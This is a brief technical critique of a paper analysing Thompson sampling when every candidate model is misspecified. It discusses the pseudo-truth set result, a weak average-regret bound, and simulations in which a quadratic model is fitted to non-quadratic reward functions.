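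*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025) analyses Thompson sampling when none of finitely many candidate models is true. The paper defines a pseudo-truth set such that, for every model outside it, some model inside fits better by a fixed margin whichever action the agent takes. It proves that the expected posterior weight outside this set shrinks exponentially. But the theorem does not determine what happens inside the set, which can be large. In the example above, the set contains both models because each fits better under one of the actions.

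Dai also proves that the average regret per period stays below a constant. This is a weak guarantee, since any rule satisfies it when rewards are bounded. If one of the candidate models were true, the average regret of Thompson sampling would tend to zero.

In Dai's simulations, the agent assumed that reward was a quadratic function of its action, as revenue might be a quadratic function of price. The true function was two straight lines meeting at a breakpoint in the first case, and a quadratic with a sudden drop in a narrow band around the peak in the second. In the second case, the parameter estimates with the highest posterior weight did not converge to a single point, and the average regret over 50 runs levelled off above zero.

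Dai considers the regret fairly robust compared with the case where the models are correct. That may reassure a seller who loses a little revenue. But if the drop at the peak were a disaster, none of the agent's models could represent it, and a constant average regret could mean a steady rate of disasters.
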